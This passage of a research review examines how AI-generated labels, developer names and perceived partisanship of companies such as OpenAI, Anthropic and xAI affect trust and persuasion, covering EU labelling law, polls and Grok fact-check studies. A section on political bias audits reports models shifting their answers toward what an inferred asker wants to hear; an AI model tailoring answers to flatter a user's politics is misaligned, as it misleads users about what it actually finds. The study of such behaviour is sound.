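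The average ratings of the story were 4.72, 4.37 and 4.52 out of 7. The differences were not significant, but the main analysis had only 254 participants and could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. The averages were also close even though people disagreed somewhat: those who liked AI were much more willing to recommend a story by Claude, and those who disliked it were less willing. Guesses about effort may matter a little. Among people who saw Claude's name, those who guessed a longer writing time enjoyed the story more (r = 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), though perhaps they guessed high because they had enjoyed it.

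### When the label reaches beliefs

An AI label does not always lower ratings. In an experiment in the spring of 2024, 433 people on a Chinese survey platform each rated eight posts about food and health in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, four from accurate science and four from debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red label warning that the content had been detected as AI-generated. The label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.21 on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones.

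The researchers had predicted the reverse, hoping that a label would make people check more carefully. They suggest that the machine heuristic makes false but factual-sounding claims seem objective, while readers find an AI too cold to explain real science well. They did not measure either process. The result is also hard to reconcile with Altay and Gilardi's, where the label hurt true and false headlines about equally. The two studies differed in topic, country and label wording, and eight posts is a small set. If the result holds up, the label would make true and false posts harder to tell apart, which is worse than reducing trust.

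Labels have a clearer effect on belief when they are applied to pictures. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades largely by seeming to record something that happened, so learning that AI made it removes most of the evidence, whereas the quality of an argument about importing medicines doesn't depend on who wrote it.

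By that logic, a label should matter little in a conversation full of facts and evidence, and one large experiment supports this. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, some other belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI, and others to "an expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels.

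A Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, favoured the model without the label by more than 500,000 to 1. This overstates the evidence against a small label effect, because the simpler model also left out the chatbot's conversational style and all interactions between label, style and topic. The human label was also vague. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people in the "expert" group clearly believed their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

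Ballot and colleagues used a similar design on a more personal subject and got a different result. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them over three rounds about a Covid conspiracy theory they believed. Some participants knew that their partner was an AI, while others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

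Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by about 12.9 under the human label. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Their participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide. The lower neutrality rating statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. But people gave these ratings after the argument, so they may have called the AI biased because it had just disagreed with them.

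Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to count. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but nobody under the AI label could fail that check, which is the problem Aronow and colleagues warned about. If those 87 people had not changed their minds at all, adding them back to the roughly 180 who believed the human label would lower that group's average to about 8.8 points, still above the 7.1 for the AI label but close enough for chance to explain the difference. That assumption is pessimistic, since even people who knew they were talking to an AI moved by 7 points, so the true gap is probably between this smaller one and the reported one.

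Other evidence is consistent with Ballot's. In Goel (2025), *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, participants discussed false beliefs common among Democrats or Republicans with what they thought was a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. All of them were talking to ChatGPT. The human-expert label increased belief change, and the ChatGPT label did not. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for some of the loss.

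Ballot and colleagues think the topic explains why they and Boissin's team disagree. In the earlier study that both followed, the most popular conspiracy theory was about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which affects few people's lives today. People who have refused a vaccine have more at stake and may consider the source more carefully. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots since 2024, after bad experiences and critical news coverage. If so, the penalty may not fade with familiarity, as the British experiment suggested it would. Repeating one design with the same topics in different years would show which explanation is right.

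The table compares the AI label with a human label, or with no label, in the studies that measured both people's views and how they judged the source or text.

| Study | Compared with | Effect on judgements | Effect on views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | Human label | No significant effect on accuracy | 1.04 points less movement out of 100, not significant |
| Wang and colleagues, news article | No label | Accuracy down 0.163 of a five-point scale | Support down 0.022 of a five-point scale, not significant |
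| *Labeling AI-generated media online*, images (second experiment) | No label | Credibility down 0.34 standard deviations | Belief down 0.25 standard deviations |
| Ballot and colleagues, Covid conversations | Human label | Neutrality down 0.52 standard deviations | Belief change smaller by 0.30 standard deviations |

In the last three, the label did change judgements more than views. The claim therefore holds as a comparison of the two effects, but labels can change views too. In the Covid conversations, the belief change under the AI label was a little over half that under the human label. Overall, a written argument on a subject people care little about probably loses almost none of its effect when labelled as AI, but an image or a conversation about one's own health can lose quite a lot.

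### Learning from an adviser's record

In all these experiments, people see a label and have a single encounter, whereas people who use a chatbot every day also see how often it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied repeated encounters. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for one answer. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and people learned the correct answer after every conversation.

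On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. AI advisers that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded participants 90% of the time, compared with 55% for those that had been right on two. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain. The gap between AI advisers may reflect lost trust as much as gained trust, because participants who initially disagreed with the AI on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time. In an earlier experiment without feedback on the answers, a good record made no difference.

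Everyone's partner was called simply "an advisor", so this is not a label effect. Still, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, and its messages were about four times as long as a human's. It could also explain its answers better. Human advisers sometimes defended a correct answer with invented facts, which may be why they got less credit for being right. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people expect past behaviour to predict future behaviour better for a machine than for a person. If so, people's experience with a model could soon matter more than its initial label, but only on questions where they find out the answer.

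### What labelling law requires

The main labelling law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *AI Act update*, a summary from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, providers (the companies that build AI systems) must ensure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) must tell people when they use systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric data, and must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

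The law gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The other duties, and the marking duty for newer systems, have applied since 2 August. Fines for failing to comply can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A code of practice with a common "EU AI Icon" is voluntary. In the United States, the two labelling bills of 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

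The duty to label text covers only text that has had no human review or editorial control, as the news agency Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026) reports. Altay and Gilardi's readers assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human supervision, and under this rule they would usually be right. But a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since an editor may have checked an AI's draft and published it without a label.

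Whether an AI is "obvious" also depends on the setting. Nearly everyone recognised GPT-5 as an AI in the advice experiment, but many people in Boissin's study thought GPT-4o was a human after hearing it described as an expert.

None of the Article 50 duties requires anyone to name the developer or the model. Chatbot users usually see a name on the screen anyway, but a reader of an unreviewed AI article on a news site may see only that an AI wrote it, and would have to look elsewhere to find out whether the model came from Google, xAI or a Chinese company.

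## How AI developers come to be seen as partisan

A developer's name can bring party politics into a reader's judgement only if the reader associates the developer with a party or political side. A developer is politically coded when many people recognise its name and most of them associate it with the same side. If half of a company's critics think it serves the left and half think it serves the right, it is controversial but not politically coded.

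People can come to see an AI developer as partisan because of the politics of its owner or chief executive, its disputes with government, the slant they see in its model's answers, or the kind of people who use its product. These cues often conflict. Elon Musk, who owns Grok, held a powerful position under Donald Trump, yet in a 2025 study, readers who did not know which model they were reading rated Grok's answers as further left than those of any other company's models except OpenAI's.

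Pollsters rarely ask which political side people think an AI company is on. They usually ask how much people like or trust the company, then compare Republicans' answers with Democrats'. A gap between the two is imperfect evidence that people see the company as partisan, since Republicans may like it more simply because they like AI more.

### Owners and executives

Musk has publicly changed Grok's politics. In July 2025 a user of X, his social network, asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* The version he released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning birth rates too low to sustain the population.

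In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), whether people liked Grok seemed to depend less on the product than on how they already felt about Elon Musk. The pollsters recorded 1,087 US adults answering open questions about AI between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed and sorted the answers. The exception was the news that Grok had shared sexualised images of women and minors, which drew strongly negative reactions across the usual divides.

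The perception of OpenAI as partisan comes mostly from its executives' political donations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. In early 2026 a boycott campaign called QuitGPT cited the Brockmans' donation in urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The people most likely to join such a boycott already opposed Trump, so the campaign is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks of OpenAI.

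Other technology executives have courted Trump too. Brookings mentions Mark Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship" at Meta and a plaque on a gold base that Apple's Tim Cook gave the president. Democrats who dislike these gestures may associate the whole industry with Trump, which would lower their opinion of every developer without making any one stand out.

### Disputes with government

Conservatives have complained about left-leaning AI at least since Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and the US Founding Fathers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias. In 2025 Trump issued an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which seeks to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings notes that the order treats ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic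 racism as ideological. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, objects in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to define or measure such bias, which in effect leaves the decision to technology executives. Through the order, the head of one party claims that AI is biased, and people can believe or reject that claim without reading any chatbot answers.

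Anthropic's dispute with the same administration began over military use of its model, Claude. The company refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. MeriTalk reports that after months of failed negotiations, Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026).

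Hegseth had used two different laws, so the dispute went through two sets of courts.

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March 2026, saying the government seemed to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public (DW reported the order). In August she ruled that designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that the Pentagon had gone on pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.
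- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable, because a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. It rejected the claim that he had retaliated against the company for its views.

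On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse still thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

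The dispute could have led Republicans to see Anthropic as an opponent. Slingshot Strategies reports praise for Anthropic's refusal "across party lines", and some respondents took the blacklisting as proof that the company had been right. But the three people it quotes praising Anthropic are all Democrats, one of whom also called OpenAI "traitors to humanity". Spoken answers are useful for learning people's reasons, but the quotations don't show how many Republicans agreed.

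### The people who use the product

People may also judge a chatbot's politics by its users, as they do with television channels. There is much less evidence for this than for the other reasons people see a chatbot as partisan. EMI Research Solutions, a market research firm, found that 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were familiar with ChatGPT, so its audience does little to make it seem partisan. Grok and Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers, differ more in which party's supporters ask them to check facts.

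Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network, Truth Social, is the best example of a product with a partisan audience. It runs on Perplexity, and its makers seem to have changed little besides the sources it cites, which are a handful of conservative outlets. In late 2025, Brookings gave Truth Search and six other chatbots two political quizzes. Truth Search scored as liberal on both the economic and social questions of the 62-question Political Compass Test, and as "outsider left" on a Pew Research Center quiz. A Democrat who judged Truth Search by its users would probably expect different answers.

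### Party gaps in the polls

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America each year and compares their scores by party. In 2024 OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In 2026 it scored 12 points higher, while Anthropic's scores from the two parties differed by 1 point, according to Axios. Anthropic ranked 15th out of 100 and OpenAI 68th. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that for a decade the public had seen big technology companies as more progressive, but that the AI firms had now shifted to the right, "with the exception of Anthropic".

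The Harris Poll (2026) surveyed 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March, but each person rated only two companies they already knew, so about 325 people rated each company. If a third of them were Republicans, a third were Democrats, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about ±5 points for a party gap and about ±7.5 for a change in the gap between two years. OpenAI's 11-point change is larger than the ±7.5 margin, but Anthropic's true gap could be anything from about 6 points in one party's favour to about 4 in the other's.

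Timing is a bigger problem for the Anthropic figure. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March, and the survey ended on 3 March, so nearly everyone who rated Anthropic did so before the designation. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the dispute has made the company partisan. Anthropic was also new to the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier gap to compare.

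OpenAI's industry may explain much of its 12 points. The partisan gap also widened at TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X, which had nothing to do with Brockman's donation. Republicans now trust AI companies in general more than Democrats do. Morning Consult, another polling company, measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In March and April 2026, average net trust across leading AI brands was 18.8 among Republicans, 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). A separate trend line in the same report falls among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while the Republican line stays near 18.

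To isolate the party gap specific to one developer, a pollster would have to subtract the gap for AI companies in general, just as an experimenter subtracts the response to "an AI model" from the response to "Grok". By this measure, a company with no party gap in an industry that leans Republican is doing unusually well among Democrats. People may therefore see Anthropic as more partisan than its 1-point gap suggests, though that figure is too imprecise to be sure.

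The newest polls with results by party are about AI itself. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In February, YouGov (2026) found that only 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal. Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats, but only a minority in either party did.

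Even so, neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Democrats had a small edge in a survey from the first week of October, but many people were unsure or trusted neither party (Navigator Research, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling*, 2026). If people don't know which party to trust on AI, they probably haven't all decided which party each AI company is aligned with.

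### Names that many people do not know

Many Americans have not heard of some AI developers. In a YouGov survey of 2,187 registered voters from 13 to 20 March 2026, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, compared with 96% for Google. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, an invented company included in the survey, so respondents were rarely ticking names at random. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, also found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic and 10 points more likely to have heard of OpenAI, while awareness of xAI was about equal.

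More people know the products than their developers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which asked 1,690 adults, 51% had heard of Claude and 51% of Grok, although only 9% and 8% of those who knew at least one AI tool had used them in the past month. Verasight listed Grok as "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", which probably raised its figure. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* put awareness of Grok at about 38% in mid-2026. The surveys differ in their samples and questions, but most people clearly learn much less from the label "built by xAI" than from "Grok", and they may learn less from "Grok" than from Musk's name.

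People can also have heard of a company without having a view of it. Laughlin reports that in March and April, when the Pentagon dispute was in the news, 73% of adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, 80% had none on xAI and 44% had none on OpenAI. Most of Slingshot's respondents had little to say about individual companies because they could not tell them apart. In June, Verasight asked people whether they would trust the US government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation.

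A developer's name can't work as a party cue for readers who don't recognize it, because they have nothing to connect it to. A reader who has never heard of xAI has no reason to expect its model to rate false claims "true" more or less often than other AI models do. By Bayes' rule, a fact-check labeled "generated by an AI model built by xAI" should persuade that reader about as much as one labeled "generated by an AI model".

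This limits what an experiment can find on average:

average label effect = s × (effect among people who connect the name to a side) + (1 − s) × (effect among everyone else)

The average effect of naming a developer depends on how many people connect it with a political side. Suppose a quarter of Republicans know about Anthropic's fight with Trump and rate a text 10 points lower under its name, while the name makes no difference to the rest. Naming Anthropic then lowers the average Republican rating by only 2.5 points. A study needs 16 times as many participants to detect an effect a quarter of the size with the same reliability, so it could easily miss a strong reaction among the few people who follow the news.

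Democrats and Republicans can respond differently to a developer's name because more people in one party have heard of it, even if those who know the developer have the same opinion of it. Suppose 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans know Anthropic, and everyone who knows it rates a text 10 points higher when it is labelled as Anthropic's. Average ratings would rise by 5.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans, and the 2-point gap would come entirely from the difference in awareness. To check for this, an experiment can ask people which companies they know, and which political side, if any, they associate with each, before showing them any labels.

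Even a very well-known name may shift the average only a little. In the same June survey, Verasight asked respondents about a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Half read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference barely larger than chance would produce. Supporters and opponents of Sanders may have moved in opposite directions, but Verasight broke down the published results only by age.

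### The slant of the answers

A company's reputation is separate from the slant of its model's answers, and a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall kept the two apart by hiding the models' names. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans. The resulting 180,126 judgements, described in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), measure perceived slant, the political lean that readers see in the text itself.

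Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the AI models' answers to 18 of 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a larger left-leaning slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in seven. OpenAI's models were seen as the most left-leaning, with a perceived slant about four times that of Google's, followed by the models of Elon Musk's xAI.

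Vallone and colleagues' students saw bias against their own side. Readers of the AI answers did not simply do the same, since Democrats did not rate the answers as leaning right. The tendency to see bias against one's own side may still explain why Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

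In 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six models by counting how often their answers gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The table lists the results, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, alongside each developer's perceived slant and how well known the developer is.

| Developer | Voters who had heard of it (Alvarez and colleagues, March 2026) | Perceived slant with names hidden (Harrison, 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (The Decoder, 2026) |
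|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% | Most left-leaning | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| xAI | 15% | Second most left-leaning | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 47% | Between xAI and Google | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| DeepSeek | 42% | About neutral | 70% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Google | 96% | About neutral, least slanted | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A developer's partisan reputation can differ widely from the political slant of its model's answers. Republicans rate OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats do, yet its answers lean left on both measures. A Republican who trusts OpenAI because of its executives' politics may get answers from ChatGPT that oppose those politics. Google's model gave both sides in 93% of its answers, but conservatives who remember the Gemini pictures might not expect that.

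Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. It took only right-leaning positions on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public view. In earlier tests, Brookings found that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test since 2024, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

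Different methods can also produce opposite results for the same chatbot. Arya, built by the conservative network Gab, was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on the Brookings quizzes, but half of its answers in the *Post*'s test contained only left-leaning arguments. The quizzes made chatbots choose from fixed options, while the *Post* examined the arguments they gave. Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests. The table's two results for DeepSeek probably differ for similar reasons. Neither method can show what a neutral answer would be. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so an answer that leaves them out may be accurate rather than biased.

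The slant of an answer also depends on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models the same 500 survey questions, chosen because Republicans and Democrats differ most on them, and changed only how the asker introduced themselves. For each question, they used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether the model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. This distance is roughly how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far, to match the other.

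When askers did not introduce themselves, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker wrote "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the figure fell to 14–43%. The matching sentence for a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. By the distance measure, the models shifted about eight times as far right for the Republican as they shifted left for the Democrat. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed almost nothing.

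Törnberg and Schimmel think the models infer who is asking even when nobody tells them. They asked each model which option "the person asking this question wants to hear". When the person gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the person, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the questions were multiple choice. If this view is right, tests of political bias partly measure how models respond to the people who run them.

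All six models moved right for the conservative asker, which is better evidence that they adapt to their audience than the correlation Törnberg and Schimmel cite. They found that the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right (r = 0.80), and take this as a sign that the models have no fixed ideology. But the correlation rests on only six models, and a change correlates with its starting point almost automatically if the models end up in roughly the same place.

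If chatbots adapt like this in ordinary use, two people who ask the same chatbot the same question may get different answers, and a Republican may see less slant than the *Post* did. But few people state their party when they ask a question. Researchers would need to run a test with real users to learn whether a model infers someone's politics from an ordinary conversation and adapts as strongly.

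## Naming the model, or the country it comes from

Grok's name seems more likely than any other model's to split readers by party. More people know the name than know its developer, and many of them connect it with Musk. Its effect is also easy to study because Grok's answers are public. Anyone on X can reply to a post, tag Grok and ask whether the post is true, and the answer appears in the thread under Grok's name. Perplexity has an account that does the same, so researchers can compare two named models doing the same job on one platform.

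### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that 17.8% of a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok alone were fact-check requests, but their sample covered all languages and only the spring of 2025.

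People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In a thread announcing the paper, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. The make-up of X's audience can't explain both gaps, because if X simply had more Republicans, more of them would have used both bots. Renault and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that attitudes to particular models are polarising. That seems likely, but people chose their own bot, and a Republican might ask Grok because of Musk, because its answers are more entertaining or because everyone they follow already tags it.

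Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, and the remaining third were milder mismatches. On a sample of 100 posts, professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, with Grok 54.5% of the time and with Perplexity 57.7% of the time. With only 100 posts, chance could easily produce the 3-point gap between the bots, so these figures are not a good reason to trust one bot and dismiss the other.

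Grok also didn't favor Republicans, even though they prefer it. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. This doesn't measure how accurate each party's posts are in general, because the bots rated only posts that users asked about, and users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts.

The bots may also be displacing Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that Renault and colleagues saw a substantial drop in proposed notes after Grok arrived, though they don't claim that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts that attracted notes and the posts that people asked Grok about, and think the two systems complement each other. If Grok is replacing notes, more of the corrections on X now appear under a name that one party likes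 much more than the other, and fewer come from a crowd of users.

### What happened when people learned it was Grok

Renault and colleagues tested the effect of the name in a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Earlier results were weaker. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did.

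When participants learned which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. This is the most direct evidence so far that naming a model can polarise responses.

The paper's abstract doesn't give the size of the split or which party caused it, and the name's effect on the average correction depends on both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unnamed fact-check moves both parties 10 points towards the truth. If Grok's name raises that to 14 for Republicans and lowers it to 6 for Democrats, the parties are 8 points apart but the average correction is still 10. If the name leaves Republicans at 10 and lowers Democrats to 2, the gap is again 8 points, but the average correction falls by 40%, to 6.

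The contrast with Perplexity is also less certain than it looks, because the abstract reports no direct test of whether the party gap differed between the two bots. If the gap were 6 points for Grok and 3 points for Perplexity, each with a margin of error of 5 points, only the Grok gap would be statistically significant. But the difference between the gaps would be 3 points with a margin of about 7, so the data would not show that the two names had different effects. Each bot also wrote its own fact-checks, so they probably differed in wording and verdict.

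Perplexity's name may have been neutral, but that could change if more Democrats learn that the company's technology runs the chatbot on Trump's social network.

Another experiment suggests that people reacted more to Grok's reputation than to any slant in its text. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two nameless chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was instructed to convey its side's principles. Participants saw a list of each bot's typical sources, and coloured badges marked every source in its answers as left or right, but nobody told them outright that the bots were liberal or conservative.

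Across two experiments with 705 Americans, people trusted false headlines less and true ones more after consulting either bot. The bot's politics mattered only when a true headline went against a participant's politics. In that case, a bot from the other side raised their trust in the headline by less than a like-minded or moderate bot did.

These results are encouraging about slanted sources in general, but they do not measure the effect of a label, because the two bots wrote different answers. Participants could also question the bot for as long as they liked, whereas people who scroll past a Grok verdict rarely question it. Participants' willingness to listen had a downside, because the bots changed their trust in headlines even when the verdict was wrong or inconclusive.

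### ChatGPT as a judge of the news

Naming ChatGPT seems to have put people off less than naming Grok, at least until recently. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people each to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Another saw a bias rating from Ground News, which classifies news as left, centre or right. A third saw the Ground News ratings reversed, and a fourth saw no signal.

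On average, ChatGPT and Ground News both raised accuracy ratings, Ground News by slightly more. But Ground News worked well only on headlines that suited the reader's politics, and it had less effect on conservatives than on liberals and moderates. ChatGPT's verdicts raised ratings by similar amounts across the political spectrum, whether or not the headline suited the reader's politics. Invented counts of likes and shares had no reliable effect on anyone.

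Hoq and colleagues suggest that feedback from an algorithm may escape the partisan distrust people feel towards institutions. But in their further analysis, readers' politics did affect their responses to particular verdicts. Liberals reacted most strongly when ChatGPT rated a headline inaccurate.

The bigger difficulty is that the two signals carried different information. ChatGPT judged whether the headline was accurate, whereas Ground News classified its politics, and a conservative has reason to trust a headline less after reading that it comes from the left. People may have responded evenly to ChatGPT because of its name, because they trust machines or because it gave a verdict. To find out, the researchers would have needed to show some participants the same verdicts under another name.

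The result may also be out of date, because the party gap in OpenAI's reputation widened sharply between 2024 and 2026.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have put several developers' names on the same text and compared how the two parties responded. The names would probably matter, because users trust some developers more than others. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) had users choose which of two AI providers they trusted more, and they chose Claude over ChatGPT by 59% to 41% and over Gemini by 66% to 34%. People can also trust a product they have never used. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, and the figure for Gemini was 60%.

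Someone who trusts Claude more than Gemini won't necessarily rate the same paragraph higher with Claude's name on it. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They knew which model had written each answer, because the researchers wanted brand expectations to influence them as they would in ordinary use. Every answer carried its own model's name, so a student's preference for Claude could have come from the name or from the answer itself.

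In the missing experiment, researchers would show Republicans and Democrats the fact-check about the fee, attributed to "an AI model", Grok, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They would then test whether the party gap appears only among people who had already said they connect the name with a party.

### An American chatbot and a Chinese one

Researchers have come closer to this design by varying the developer's country. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans read an introduction to a newly released AI model. About half read about DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and the rest about ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. The introductions were otherwise identical, and both praised the model as a triumph of its country's innovation.

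Participants rated how much they trusted the model and then debated it for three rounds. The topic was either "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid". Everyone was in fact debating OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the participant's side.

On average, participants' agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 out of 100. Whether the chatbot was labeled Chinese or American made no significant difference, though the researchers had predicted a smaller shift under the Chinese label. They also used GPT-5.5 to score all 1,209 messages from participants, without giving it the labels. In its scores, people conceded points and argued back at similar rates under both labels.

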